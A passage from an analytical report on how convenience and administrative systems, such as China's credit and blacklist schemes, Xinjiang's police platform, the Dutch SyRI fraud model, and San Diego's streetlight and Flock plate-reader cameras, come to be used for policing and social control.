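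Deleting records quickly protects people against searches, since nobody could have obtained SafeWA check-ins that had already been deleted. It would not have helped the depositors, because an official with a list of their names could still turn their codes red. They needed a system that required a recorded medical reason for every red code and had someone outside Feng's chain of command check those reasons. Henan did have rules on changing codes, but the five people who broke them were in charge of applying them.

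Age checks now control entry to some websites. Britain has required pornography sites to check visitors' ages since July 2025, and Australia has required large social media platforms to keep out children under 16 since December 2025. Some checks estimate age from a face, while others ask for an identity document. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained about 70,000 users' identity photographs, which a contractor had handled in disputes about age. This was theft rather than a new official use, but it was possible only because somebody had kept the pictures. Storing people's names with the sites they visit creates a log far more revealing than a restaurant's guest list, whereas a check that confirms a visitor is old enough and stores nothing leaves little for thieves or police to obtain.

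## Did scoring systems grow out of credit and welfare administration?

Besides China's health codes, which sorted people into three colours, there are systems that rank people by points or flag those who look suspicious. Of the best-known examples, only China's Sesame Credit clearly began as a convenience. Governments built the others to reward, punish or investigate people, although they saved work by using existing tickets, meters and benefit files.

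### China has no single citizen score

The Chinese government does not give every citizen a single score that falls when they misbehave and eventually stops them boarding a plane, although many people outside China believe it does. The belief combines features of three separate systems: a company's three-digit credit score, city schemes that add and deduct points for behaviour, and a court blacklist that blocks travel. SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a research brief from Stanford University, adds a fourth, the government's ordinary financial credit reports.

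The Chinese government encouraged the confusion by using the label "social credit" for many different things. The Chinese word for credit, *xinyong*, also means trustworthiness. According to International Intrigue's *China's new social credit rules just dropped*, the idea dates from about 2002, and a six-year plan followed in 2014. The plan aimed to improve "sincerity" in government, business, society and the courts, according to a translation on the website China Copyright and Media. *Trust is good, control is better*, a Leiden University dissertation, describes the programme as a response to a perceived moral crisis and finds that the Party's hopes for technology often clashed with what officials managed to implement.

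Ant Financial, the finance arm of the online retailer Alibaba, launched Sesame Credit in 2015 because most Chinese people had no credit card and little borrowing history for a lender to check. The China Story's *Is China’s Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?* explains that the company monitored users' shopping habits and turned them into a three-digit score. One executive suggested that buying beer could make a person look less trustworthy. People with a high score could rent a bicycle or book a hotel room without paying a deposit.

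Sesame Credit was therefore introduced for convenience, but it was linked to coercion almost from the start. In 2015 the Supreme People's Court began sharing its blacklist with the company, which lowered the scores of people on the list. A court punishment thus spread to a commercial score, but the state neither took over the score to punish people nor made it official. The central bank declined to license Sesame Credit as a credit bureau, and in 2018 it licensed a joint company in which Sesame holds a minority stake.

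The city schemes are closer to the popular picture. Rongcheng, a small coastal city in Shandong province, started each adult resident with 1,000 points. Officials added points for good deeds such as volunteering, and deducted them for offences recorded by the police and other departments. They deducted 5 points for a traffic ticket and, under rules from 2016, 50 points for spreading "harmful information" online. Residents with high scores could get cheaper winter heating and better terms on loans.

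Rongcheng reused administrative records, but it designed its scoring scheme from the start to change people's behaviour, so the scheme was not a convenience later turned to control. For most residents, it probably meant gaining or missing small favours. Deducting points for online posts is more serious because it is meant to deter speech, even if the penalty is only a lost heating discount.

Such schemes are also rarer than their fame suggests. SCCEI counts 19 among about 330 cities. Other places used the label for narrower penalties. The China Story mentions cities that blacklisted people during the pandemic for refusing to wear a mask or take a test, but says governments rarely integrated these experiments or expanded them widely.

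### The court blacklist

The flight ban comes from the courts. In 2010 the Supreme People's Court began letting judges bar debtors who had disobeyed a judgment from flying and making other expensive purchases. In 2013 it created a public blacklist of people who could comply with a judgment but refuse. People on the list may not fly, take the fastest trains, stay in luxury hotels or send their children to expensive private schools. By the end of 2018 the ban had blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets.

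The courts also use shame. Blacklisted people's names may be displayed in public places and online, and others may share screenshots, according to a blog post from the University of Cologne. The screenshots may keep circulating even after a debtor pays and gets off the list.

This system was coercive from the start, since it is meant to make life difficult for people until they obey. It is also easier to defend than most of the systems in earlier chapters, because a court has already heard each case and the debtor can usually end the punishment by paying. But the courts enforced it through checks that had been built for other purposes. In 2011 the railways began tying tickets for fast trains to passengers' identity numbers, with the stated aim of stopping ticket touts. The Supreme People's Court added the fastest trains to the ban in 2015. By then, enforcing it took little more than sending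 the railways a list of identity numbers, so the anti-tout measure had already covered most of F, the cost of building the system.

### What the rules allow in 2026

Beijing has tried to restrain local officials who punish people under the label of social credit. According to China Justice Observer, central rules from December 2020 required them to follow the law when they record dishonest behaviour, compile blacklists and impose penalties. The Party leadership and the cabinet went further in March 2025 with 23 measures, the *Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System* (2025). Cities and departments with the means may still rate individuals, but the measures describe these ratings as a guide for giving rewards. They also forbid officials to include private information or anything unrelated to credit in the ratings.

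Any penalty that reduces a person's rights now needs a basis in a law or regulation, but a regulation passed by a province or city is enough. People on a list of serious offenders can still lose access to government funding, tax breaks and civil service jobs, and the guidelines require new lists for the property market, the internet and the labour market.

The same guidelines also require government bodies to share credit information by default through a national platform. Officials are also supposed to accept a single credit report in place of separate certificates showing that an applicant has no record of violations. This will spare people trips to government offices, but it also gives officials one place to look when they want to refuse somebody. The rules limiting penalties have become tighter as the system's capability has grown, but a later government could relax those rules and would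 already have the platform.

None of this amounts to a national score, as Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025) confirmed after the guidelines came out. China also had no national social credit law as of January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*. Much of the recent work concerns companies. Under rules in force since 1 April 2026, a company can apply to have negative records removed, according to CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China*. That month, Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) announced common standards for rating companies, partly to help small ones borrow.

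### Xinjiang's police platform

While Beijing was debating limits on social credit, police systems across the country faced far fewer restrictions, according to MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021*. Xinjiang, the north-western region where most Uyghurs live, is the extreme case. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which gathers data on residents and flags people for officials to investigate. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2018) reported that officials sent some of those flagged to "political education" camps and held them there indefinitely without trial.

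Human Rights Watch then obtained a November 2017 version of the phone app that officials used to communicate with the platform. It hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer the app, and published the results in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The investigators could read the app's code and rebuild many of its forms. But they had no password and did not connect to the police servers, so they could not see the central system or count how many people each kind of alert affected.

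The forms show which everyday records the police used and what officers had to do about them.

| Record | What raised an alert | What the officer had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel purchases | The person buying petrol was not the car's registered owner | Find out whether the person had borrowed, rented or bought the car |
| Electricity meter | A household used an "unusual" amount | Ask about new appliances, building work or cutting tools |
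| Phone | It dropped out of sight, or somebody other than the account holder used it | Find out why and judge whether the person was suspicious |
| Checkpoint | An identity card, face or phone matched somebody on a list | Collect information, hold the person for questioning or make an arrest |

Some checkpoints secretly read the identifying numbers of people's phones. The platform also appears to have drawn on parcel deliveries, including X-ray pictures of the packages. The analysis was often crude, and much of it seems to have consisted of simple rules such as "if the driver is not the registered owner, investigate". The app listed 36 types of people for special attention, including people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm" and people who seldom used their front door. It also treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, among them WhatsApp.

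A former detainee whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim could move around freely for a week after his release. Then an orange alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall, and police took him to the station. They told him the list changed every day and advised him to stay away from public places. In *China* (2020), Human Rights Watch examined a leaked list of detainees from Aksu prefecture and concluded that the platform had apparently flagged them before officials evaluated them and sent them to camps.

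Most of the behaviour the app flagged had no clear connection with violence, although it did prompt officers to look for violent material on phones. The Chinese government says that surveillance in Xinjiang prevents terrorism, and the region had suffered deadly attacks, including the bombing of a market in its capital in 2014. But police looking mainly for bombers would have little reason to investigate everyone whose relative has a new phone number.

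The Xinjiang system was a police system from the beginning. In March 2016 the state-owned military contractor CETC announced a contract to collect data on citizens' everyday behaviour and predict terrorism. Among the system's data sources, electricity meters are the clearest case of function creep, since utilities install them to bill customers. Fuel purchase records are probably not a case of it. Drivers do not need to identify themselves to buy petrol, and Xinjiang began making them swipe their identity cards at petrol stations in July 2016, four months after CETC's announcement.

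Officials also gathered much of the data by hand. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit people regularly in their homes, and many later typed what they learned into the app. One official lamented that colleagues' eyes were tired and red from keeping up with the work the platform required. Existing records made the surveillance more detailed, but a government willing to assign so many officials to it would probably have carried it out without them.

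### The Dutch fraud score

Dutch officials also used utility records to check how people lived. In 2005 a project called Waterproof compared water consumption with the records of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. Very low use might mean that a claimant lived somewhere else. After the data protection authority criticised the project, investigators moved this kind of matching to a separate environment they called the "black box", which they ran until 2010. Its successor, SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, "system risk indication"), gained a basis in law in 2014. The Hague District Court's judgment against SyRI, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), describes this history and how the system worked.

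Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, asked the social affairs minister to run a project, usually covering one neighbourhood. An agency linked their files, replaced names with codes and compared the records with a risk model. It then decoded the records of the people and addresses that the model had flagged and sent them to government analysts, who removed false alarms. The minister reported the rest to the bodies that had asked for the project. One possible warning sign was claiming social assistance as a single householder while receiving a healthcare allowance meant for married couples.

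The model gave points for each warning sign and picked out anyone whose total reached a fixed threshold. The government told the court that rarer signs scored more. But rarity alone is poor evidence of fraud. If a mismatch in the records occurred in 1 percent of both honest and fraudulent households, finding one would not change the odds of fraud. A sign that occurred in 10 percent of honest households and 50 percent of fraudulent ones would be much more common, yet finding it would multiply the odds of fraud by five.

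The government may have allowed for this, since rarity was only one factor in the score. Nobody outside the government could check, because it kept the signs and the model secret, arguing that people would otherwise adjust their behaviour. It did not show them to the judges either.

In February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life. The court accepted the use of new technology to fight welfare fraud as legitimate, since the government put that fraud at between half a billion and one billion euros, and it found the law's stated purpose specific enough. But it objected that officials could draw on 17 categories of data, so broad that the judges found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" outside them, and that no independent body reviewed a project in advance. The law did not require anyone to tell people that the system had flagged them,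 although a report could stay on file for two years and the police could ask for it.

Officials had used SyRI only in what they called problem districts. The claimants argued that this stigmatised poor people and migrants, since investigators who look only in those districts will find fraud only there. The court held that there was a risk of bias and that, because the model was secret, nobody could tell whether the safeguards were adequate. It did not find that SyRI had discriminated.

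SyRI was designed for investigation from the start. It grew out of a 2003 agreement between public bodies to form joint anti-fraud teams, and it never made a benefit easier to claim. But its data came from ordinary administration, and people had supplied much of it to get a benefit, pay their taxes or insure their health. The consequences of a SyRI report were milder than losing a ration card, because a report could trigger an investigation but officials could not use it as the only ground for a penalty. The system was also small, with only five projects launched after the law took effect.

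The claimants in the Netherlands could sue the government and win. Daum observes in *Untrustworthy* that China lacks independent courts that might check police power, so Alim had no comparable way to challenge the alarm at the mall. The court in The Hague made the Dutch government stop using SyRI, but the government kept its records, and the court left in force the wider law that lets agencies share data to fight fraud. The EU has since banned some kinds of social scoring.

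## What happens when police can search cameras installed for other purposes?

A SyRI project usually covered a single Dutch neighbourhood, but an American police officer can search tens of thousands of cameras, most of them in other towns, by typing in a number plate and a short reason. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, sells these number-plate readers to neighbourhoods and towns, mainly to protect against theft.

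For an agency that bought no cameras, a shared database lowers every cost in the earlier rule. The agency pays no building cost (F), and its adaptation cost (r) shrinks to the time it takes to type a query. The political cost (P) falls on the council that bought the cameras, because residents protest to the council and not to an agency three states away.

Suppose a town buys 20 cameras from Flock, which lets a police department search cameras nationwide if it shares its own. If the town's police agree, they can search more than 80,000 cameras, and thousands of agencies can search the town's 20. This helps a detective follow a stolen car over the county line, but the council was probably thinking about local theft when it voted to buy the 20 cameras.

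### San Diego's streetlights

San Diego's police began with a less powerful system, which covered only one city and required a request for each piece of video. In December 2016 the city council unanimously approved a contract with GE Current, then part of General Electric, to fit about 8,600 streetlights with efficient lamps and put sensors on about 4,200 of them. Voice of San Diego, a local news site, reported that General Electric offered a $30 million loan, which the city could repay over 13 years from its energy savings. The sensors would count cars and pedestrians and find empty parking spaces. The city eventually installed about 3,200 sensors.

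The sensors used cameras to count, and every five minutes software turned the footage into anonymous code. The San Diego City Attorney's Office's *Report on Intelligent Cities Street Lights* (2020) gives the example of a red Subaru, which would appear in the data only as a vehicle of a certain size, passing at a certain time, speed and direction. The video itself stayed on the streetlight for five days until new footage replaced it. The officials who ran the project could not watch it, but anyone who got permission could.

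In May 2018 the City of San Diego's *Smart City Fact Sheet* (2018) promised that the streetlights would collect "no personally identifiable information". The City Attorney's Office later acknowledged that this was true of the code but not necessarily of the video. Three months after the promise, detectives investigating a killing downtown asked for footage from a nearby streetlight. By January 2020 the police had requested footage in more than 200 investigations. They wrote their own rules for requesting footage and published them seven months after the first request.

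The City Attorney's Office argued that the council had known what it was buying. The 2016 ordinance listed "public safety" among the uses, the contract mentioned access to photos and video, and one page of the council's papers listed "Surveillance" beside "Parking". But members had asked mostly about maintenance and the loan's interest rate. Two who had voted for the contract said they first heard of the police access from Voice of San Diego's reporter, and one remembered staff assuring him that the police could not get the raw video. The documents permitted the new use, but the council had never debated it, so the change fits Koops's idea of function creep.

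Most of the early requests concerned serious matters. Of the first 246 cases, 44 were homicides or attempted homicides and 79 were fatal collisions, serious-injury collisions or hit-and-runs. Eleven were vandalism and one was illegal dumping. During the 2020 protests over the treatment of Black Americans, investigators used the cameras at least 35 times in five days, mainly to look into vandalism, looting and objects thrown at police or vehicles, according to records obtained by Voice of San Diego (2020). Those are crimes, and the police were not collecting the names of everyone who marched. Still, a system for counting pedestrians was now providing evidence against people at a demonstration. Voice of San Diego noted that the police had broadened their idea of a serious crime.

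In late summer 2020, Mayor Kevin Faulconer ordered the cameras switched off until the city had a law on surveillance. Maintenance had also cost far more than the energy savings that were supposed to pay for everything, according to In These Times' *How San Diego Built a Surveillance Apparatus Under the Guise of “Sustainability”*.

The law took two more years to pass. Wray (2022) explains in *San Diego's surveillance tech ordinance receives approval* that city departments now had to hold community meetings, publish an impact report and a use policy for each surveillance technology, take it to a new Privacy Advisory Board, and get the council's approval. The council would review every approved technology annually.

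The police soon proposed 500 new streetlight cameras, this time with plate readers, and the board advised against them. Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023) reports that the council approved the cameras 7 to 2 and the readers 6 to 3. The city chose Flock to supply the readers. A few months later, the city weakened the ordinance by exempting police databases and some other systems from review, according to KPBS's *San Diego exempts police databases, security cameras from surveillance transparency law* (2024).

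The second network was a police system from the start, so it was not an example of function creep. The San Diego Police Department's *Surveillance Use Policy* (2025) forbade officers to use the cameras for parking violations or traffic enforcement. San Diego had started with traffic sensors that detectives also used, and ended up with cameras meant for detectives and no traffic sensors.

### What the Flock audit logs record

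Flock's software prompts officers for a reason, a case number or both before they run a search, then records the search in the audit log of every network searched. One town's log can therefore contain searches by police all over the country. In 2025, researchers obtained such a log from Danville, a small city in Illinois, through a public records request and gave it to the technology news site 404 Media, which published the first findings in *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, later gathered logs covering more than 12 million searches by more than 3,900 agencies.

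| Type of search | Number found | Period | Analysis by |
|---|---|---|---|
| For immigration authorities, or possibly about immigration | More than 4,000 | June 2024 to May 2025 | 404 Media |
| Connected with protests | Hundreds, by more than 50 agencies | December 2024 to October 2025 | EFF |
| Using terms for Romani people | Hundreds, by more than 80 agencies | June 2024 to October 2025 | EFF |
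| Giving an abortion as the reason | One, across 6,809 networks | May 2025 | 404 Media and EFF |

Local police ran most of the immigration searches. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that deports people, had no contract with Flock, so officers who had access searched on its behalf, sometimes as an informal favour. Every search with "immigration" listed as the reason dates from after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The cameras were already in place under the previous president, and a new government with new priorities was enough to change what police used them for.

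State law did not prevent this. Reason points out that Illinois, where Danville is, prohibits using plate data for immigration enforcement. Police elsewhere also searched cameras in California for ICE, which experts quoted in 404 Media's *California Cops Investigate Immigration Protest With AI Camera System* consider illegal. Customs and Border Protection had its own access to more than 80,000 cameras and searched them regularly. 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide* reports that one police department had not known it was sharing data with the agency. Police also searched school districts' cameras for immigration purposes, according to The 74's *ICE Taps into School Security Cameras to Aid Trump's Immigration Crackdown* (2026).

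In one well-documented search, a Texas sheriff's office looked for a woman across more than 83,000 cameras and entered the reason as "had an abortion, search for female" (EFF, 2025). The sheriff and Flock both said that her family feared for her safety. But documents that EFF later obtained show that deputies had opened a "death investigation" into a "non-viable fetus" and had asked prosecutors about charging her. Concern for her health may also have been real, but the office used cameras in Washington and Illinois, which protect access to abortion, to look for the subject of an abortion investigation, and the towns that owned those cameras had no say in that particular search.

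The protest searches are more mixed. Many officers typed "protest" without naming any crime. EFF acknowledges that others were protecting the protesters. An officer in Arizona ran three searches about a threat to throw rocks at a "No Kings" march against Trump, and one in Wichita, Kansas, ran 22 after a tip that somebody planned to do harm at protests. The word "protest" in the log isn't enough to tell the two kinds of search apart.

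Police have also used the cameras for smaller matters. EFF's May 2026 analysis found police using plate searches to check whether pupils lived in a school's district and to run background checks. Police can also search some of the cameras for people on foot. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* describes hundreds of these searches, using descriptions such as "person on skateboard", and a few mentioned race or signs of political affiliation. Techdirt, a technology blog, has collected cases of officers arrested for using Flock for personal reasons, often to follow women they knew.

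The 4,000 immigration searches equal about 0.03 percent of the 12 million searches. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different logs and partly different months, but even ten times as many immigration searches would be a third of one percent. Most searches probably concern stolen cars and ordinary suspects. But the count includes only searches for which officers disclosed an immigration purpose, so it misses any they logged just as "investigation". Searches that end in deportation also matter more than their share of the total suggests.

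### Flock's restrictions

Flock says each customer owns its data and decides who may search it. A department can refuse to share with a particular agency or leave the national network. But a department that shares its data will struggle to monitor how other agencies use it. Twelve million searches in eleven months is about 36,000 a day. No single town's cameras are included in all of them, but a small police department could not review even a tenth that many.

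After the 2025 reports, the company "paused all federal pilots", which had given agencies such as Customs and Border Protection direct access. In some states, it also began blocking searches when the officer's stated reason, such as immigration, was prohibited by state law. This kind of filter does little to stop an officer who enters a vaguer reason.

It also does nothing where sharing is legal and the owner has not objected. Officers of Florida's wildlife commission were still running searches for ICE in January 2026, each covering more than 5,000 networks, according to 404 Media's *Florida's Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE*. They openly recorded their reasons, including "Immigration (civil/administrative) - I.C.E.". Thousands of towns could presumably have opted out of such searches but had not, either because they approved or because nobody there was checking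 how their cameras were used.

Flock also told police customers in a December email, which 404 Media obtained, that network audit logs would no longer include officers' names or the plates they had searched. It cited officer safety and active investigations. These concerns had some basis, because several departments had released unredacted logs and a website let anyone check whether police had searched for a given plate, which could warn a suspect. But the change makes it much harder for an outsider to notice that one officer keeps searching for the same woman's car. Flock could have kept those details in the logs and removed them only from the copies that departments release to the public.

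"We will not add facial recognition to our devices," Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, said in a video quoted by Koebler (2026) in *Surveillance Finds a Way*. But another firm, VIDIZMO, advertises that it can export footage from Flock's system and run face recognition on it. In May 2026 its salesperson offered this to the police in Johnson City, Tennessee. Volokh suggests buying equipment that is incompatible with a second use, but this works only if nobody can export the footage to another system. A town that wants to rely on Langley's promise would also have to forbid its police to export the footage.

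### Cancellations, laws and courts

Austin, Texas, let its Flock contract lapse in mid-2025, and Evanston, Illinois, ended its contract a few months later. San Diego is apparently the largest city to have shut off a network of mounted license plate readers, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by PANA, an immigrant-rights group that campaigned against the cameras.

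In June 2026 most of San Diego's council still supported the contract. Stephen Whitburn, who had repeatedly voted for it, changed his mind in October because residents feared the cameras were helping the immigration crackdown. In November it emerged that the police had used the readers to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly having an improper relationship. Two more members then withdrew their support.

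*San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (NBC 7 San Diego, 2026) reports that police said they had used licence plate data in six internal misconduct inquiries and that their authorised uses covered this. Investigating an officer suspected of exploiting a victim is a decent purpose, but the council was alarmed that the police had also tracked the victim, and that members who had approved a tool against crime learned of this use from the news.

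At the annual review on 16 November, the council voted 7–0 to end the use of the license plate readers. It also voted 5–2 to withdraw approval for the streetlight cameras, because the contract, worth nearly $12 million, did not allow the city to keep one without the other (Balc (2026), in *San Diego shuts off all ALPR, Smart Streetlight cameras*). Mayor Todd Gloria had said in October that limiting the readers would make life easier for criminals, but he declined to use his veto, saying in a statement that "safeguards alone are not enough" (quoted in PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026)).

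Almost every officer lost access by noon the next day. Flock is to delete whatever the police had not already saved as evidence, and the hardware supplier will take the cameras down without charge. Removing the cameras matters more than switching them off, because a later council would have to pay F again to restore the network, but could switch cameras left in place back on with only a new vote.

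State legislatures have mostly allowed the networks to remain and regulated how police use them. California has barred its police from sharing license plate data with agencies outside the state since 2016, and in October 2025 its attorney general sued El Cajon, a city near San Diego, for doing so. Virginia passed a law in 2025 that lists the permitted purposes and limits data storage to 21 days. An officer can evade the list by giving a false reason for a search, but the storage limit applies whatever reason the officer gives.

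Courts have given drivers less protection. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant for a week or more of someone's phone location records, and opponents of plate readers hoped that judges would extend this to cars. In January 2026 a federal judge declined to do so in a case about Norfolk, Virginia, finding that the city's cameras did not capture enough of a driver's movements. A larger network could therefore lead to a different ruling. In November 2025 a Washington State judge held that Flock's pictures are public records, which anyone can request, and some towns switched off their cameras rather than give strangers records of residents' movements.

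### Do the cameras solve crimes?

Cameras installed for other purposes clearly help police investigate individual cases. San Diego's first streetlight cameras recorded a disguised killer walking ten blocks from a murdered shopkeeper's store until he took off his mask. They also recorded the getaway car in a restaurant shooting, and their footage disproved a driver's claim that a fire engine had forced him through a red light. Footage of a sheriff's deputy shooting a fleeing man in the back helped convict the deputy.

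The totals are weaker evidence. A case list published by the City of San Diego records 322 occasions on which police obtained streetlight footage. Police called the footage critical or helpful in 185 of them, or 57 percent. They made that judgment themselves, and "helpful" can mean anything from identifying the killer to confirming what a witness had already said. The list also doesn't show how many of the 185 cases detectives would have solved without the footage.

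Flock has made a much bolder claim, based on an estimate by its own employees, that police use its technology to solve a tenth of all reported crime in the United States. American police solve fewer than a fifth of the violent and property crimes reported to them, so Flock would have to play a part in more than half of the crimes they solve, a total that includes crimes in places with no Flock cameras. That is hard to believe. A fairer test would compare similar towns before and after they installed the readers, or the share of car thefts solved in San Diego before and after November 2026.

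### Ring's doorbells

Amazon's Ring sells doorbell cameras so that people can see who is at the door. It also gave police departments a tool for asking residents to share their video, and more than 2,000 departments signed up. Ring withdrew the tool in January 2024. Police could still ask residents for footage in person, or get it with a warrant or from the company in an emergency.

The withdrawal lasted less than two years. In 2025 Ring brought requests back through Axon, a company that makes police body cameras and stores digital evidence. In October it announced a similar link with Flock. The two companies cancelled that plan four months later, before it had started, after an outcry over a television advertisement for a feature that searches neighbours' cameras for lost dogs. Ring's arrangement with Axon remained in place.

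A Ring request is still much less intrusive than a Flock search. The police have to describe an incident and an area, and owners can ignore the request without the police learning who did. This keeps r high, since a detective who wants a car's route must persuade one household after another. But an owner's consent does not cover the people walking past, and Ring has already closed the channel to the police and reopened it without replacing any doorbells.

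## How often does this happen, and does the technology cause it?

Nobody knows what share of systems installed for convenience are later used for policing or control. Reporters wrote about Zhengzhou's health codes because officials had abused them, and about San Diego's streetlights because detectives had started asking for the video. They don't write about a bus card that has only been used to pay fares. Reported cases can therefore show how a system acquires a second use, but not how likely that is, because twenty known cases could come from 40 similar systems or from 40,000.

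Academic comparisons can have the same problem. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems, including Flock's plate readers, Moscow's Sfera and Xinjiang's police platform. It includes only systems for surveillance, policing or information control that have enough public documentation in English. The systems in democracies and autocracies shared some features, such as administrative data pooled for law enforcement and staff who did not follow the rules on human oversight. These features may well be dangerous, but plenty of harmless systems might have them too, and the sample includes no harmless systems for comparison.

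### The missing denominator

Calculating a rate would require a list of all comparable payment, ration and entry systems, compiled without regard to how they turned out. Nobody seems to have made one, and it would be hard to do. London's charging network could count as one system or as 4,400 cameras. The result would also depend on how old each system was. London had charged drivers for four years before the police first got the data, so a survey in 2005 would have recorded a system used only for its original purpose. People write about scandals and ignore uneventful systems, which makes misuse look more common than it is, but searches that nobody notices go uncounted.

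The evidence on Covid apps comes closest to a proper sample. For *Lessons from the App Store* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute chose 34 countries by region and by the pandemic's severity, measured by deaths, cases and vaccination rates, before looking for reports of repurposed data. It cites the use of data in police investigations in Singapore and Germany, and accusations that the Chinese authorities used health codes to stop protests. These three countries are about 9 percent of the sample.

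This figure is better read as a minimum than as a rate, because the institute does not claim to have found every case and most of its media reports were in English. A search for national apps could also easily miss one like SafeWA, which a single Australian state ran. There were other kinds of repurposing too. North Dakota's app passed users' locations to Foursquare, a company that helps advertisers target people by place, and Saudi Arabia turned its app into a digital identity system. By 2023 only a minority of the countries had shut down their contact-tracing apps and deleted the data, so more cases may have followed.

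The rate is easier to measure for American driving licences, since there are only 50 states and the District of Columbia to count. Licensing agencies keep a photograph of each driver, and many adopted face recognition to catch people applying under false names. TheBlaze's *Say Cheese! Some States Put Drivers' License Photos in Facial Recognition Database* (2013) cites a *Washington Post* count that found 37 states using the software, 26 of which (70 percent) gave law enforcement some form of access.

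A state can truthfully say that the police have no direct access to its licence photographs and still search them whenever the police ask. Route Fifty's *States crack down on driver's license fraud* (2015) describes a survey by the licensing agencies' own association, in which the overwhelming majority of agencies with the software did not let outsiders search their databases directly, but more than half ran searches for the police. Georgia has worked this way, according to EFF's *Resources/Database Info*.

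How often the police ask for these searches is much harder to establish. In 2017, researchers at Georgetown University sent records requests to every state. Fortune (2019) reported that many states ignored or refused them, and only Utah, Vermont and Washington gave useful answers. Utah's records showed 49 search requests from ICE in about two years. ICE needed no warrant, although the state said the searches concerned potential criminal suspects. Records gathered later showed that ICE had asked for such searches in at least 14 states since 2015.

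The 70 percent figure counts permission, while the 9 percent figure counts reported use. Licence databases probably overstate the risk for an ordinary convenience system, because government agencies hold them, they cover most adults, and detectives can use a photograph with a name attached. Covid apps probably understate it, because many lasted only two or three years. The figures suggest that police access is normal for a state identity database in the United States, but there are no figures for bus cards or office gates.

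### Would governments have built the tools anyway?

Even if convenience systems were often used for policing and control, that would not prove that the technology causes coercion. A government determined to watch its opponents might build whatever it needed anyway, and a convenience system would then let it start sooner and spend less without changing its aims. This is the main alternative to the cost-lowering account, and the cost rule helps show where the two differ.

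In the earlier example, an installed system cut the cost of a coercive use from 125 to 25. The reduction changes the decision only for officials who value the use between 25 and 125, so the disagreement is about how many real decisions fall in that range.

Xinjiang is almost certainly above the range, since the authorities were willing to send 200,000 officials into people's homes. Moscow is probably above it too, since its police had face recognition before Face Pay existed. The Bornholm police fall within the range, since they would hardly have built a national DNA database to catch burglars. London's police probably do too, because they did not replace the coverage they lost during the three-year gap. However, they may have been waiting for the link to return.

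Speed is also often more important than the rival explanation implies. Zhengzhou's officials wanted to stop a protest that was days away, so a purpose-built tool that took two years to arrive would have been useless to them.

Some capabilities are also hard to build openly at any price, because they depend on people handing over information for another reason. The best measurement of the effects comes from Venezuela. In 2004, Hugo Chávez's government obtained the names of several million voters who had tried to remove him through a recall petition, and distributed them to officials in a searchable program called Maisanta. *To Repress or to Co-opt* (Xu 2020) cites an estimate by Hsieh and colleagues that the people identified as opponents then lost 5 percent of their earnings, and that their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points. A petition is not a convenience system, but the government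 took a record collected for one purpose and reused it to punish people. Officials could not simply have paid for a better list, since few people would have signed one openly intended for punishing opponents.

### Do governments buy surveillance when they feel threatened?

The best quantitative studies mostly examine technology bought for the police, so they test the rival explanation more directly than the effects of repurposing. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news records of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with a database of nearly three million government contracts. It identified contracts with face-recognition companies and separated purchases by public security agencies from those by other public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and state banks.

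They then compared each prefecture, a unit roughly the size of a city and its surroundings, with itself over time. A rise in unrest of one standard deviation, or about 18 episodes, led to about 0.2 standard deviations more police purchases of face recognition in the next quarter. That is roughly 0.7 more contracts, against an average of 1.7 a quarter. Purchases barely rose before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it rather than preparing for it.

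Something else, such as a growing economy, might have caused both the protests and the purchases, so Beraja and colleagues used local weather to help predict unrest. A thunderstorm can affect whether people gather in the street, but it gives the police no separate reason to buy software. When the researchers looked only at the variation in unrest that weather helped to predict, the effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

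The study also used weather to test whether the technology reduced protest. Weather that usually brings people out to protest had a smaller effect where the police had already bought more face recognition. A one-standard-deviation increase in those purchases cut the effect by about a quarter, or by about half when the police bought cameras as well. Cameras alone made no detectable difference.

These findings support the rival explanation, since Chinese police under pressure bought their own tools. Unrest raises G, the expected gain, and for many local governments the increase was apparently enough to cover the full cost. But the police category includes contracts with "smart city" and urban-management units, whose systems may also count cars or manage traffic, so not all of the technology in it is purpose-built.

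As a check, Beraja and colleagues tested whether face recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies weakened the link between weather and unrest, and found no measurable effect. This is their most relevant comparison for repurposing, because we would expect some effect if Chinese police routinely and successfully used such systems against protesters. The result is modest evidence that ordinary public systems were not doing much to suppress protest. It isn't stronger because the estimate for police purchases is imprecise, so the data don't firmly establish that police and non-police purchases had different effects. The check also can't detect quieter uses, such as finding one person at a hospital.

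The pattern extends beyond China. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI from 2008 to 2021. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import it from China in years of domestic unrest, with no sign of a rise before the unrest began. There was no such increase in mature democracies, or in imports of other advanced technology such as robotics.

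Most of these deals appear to be for purpose-built surveillance, but the results are very similar for deals labelled "smart city" alone. The label therefore doesn't establish that a system was bought for convenience. If a government signs a smart-city contract just after riots, better traffic management may be a real benefit without being the reason for the purchase. Counting such a system as a convenience later turned to policing and control would overstate the technology's causal role.

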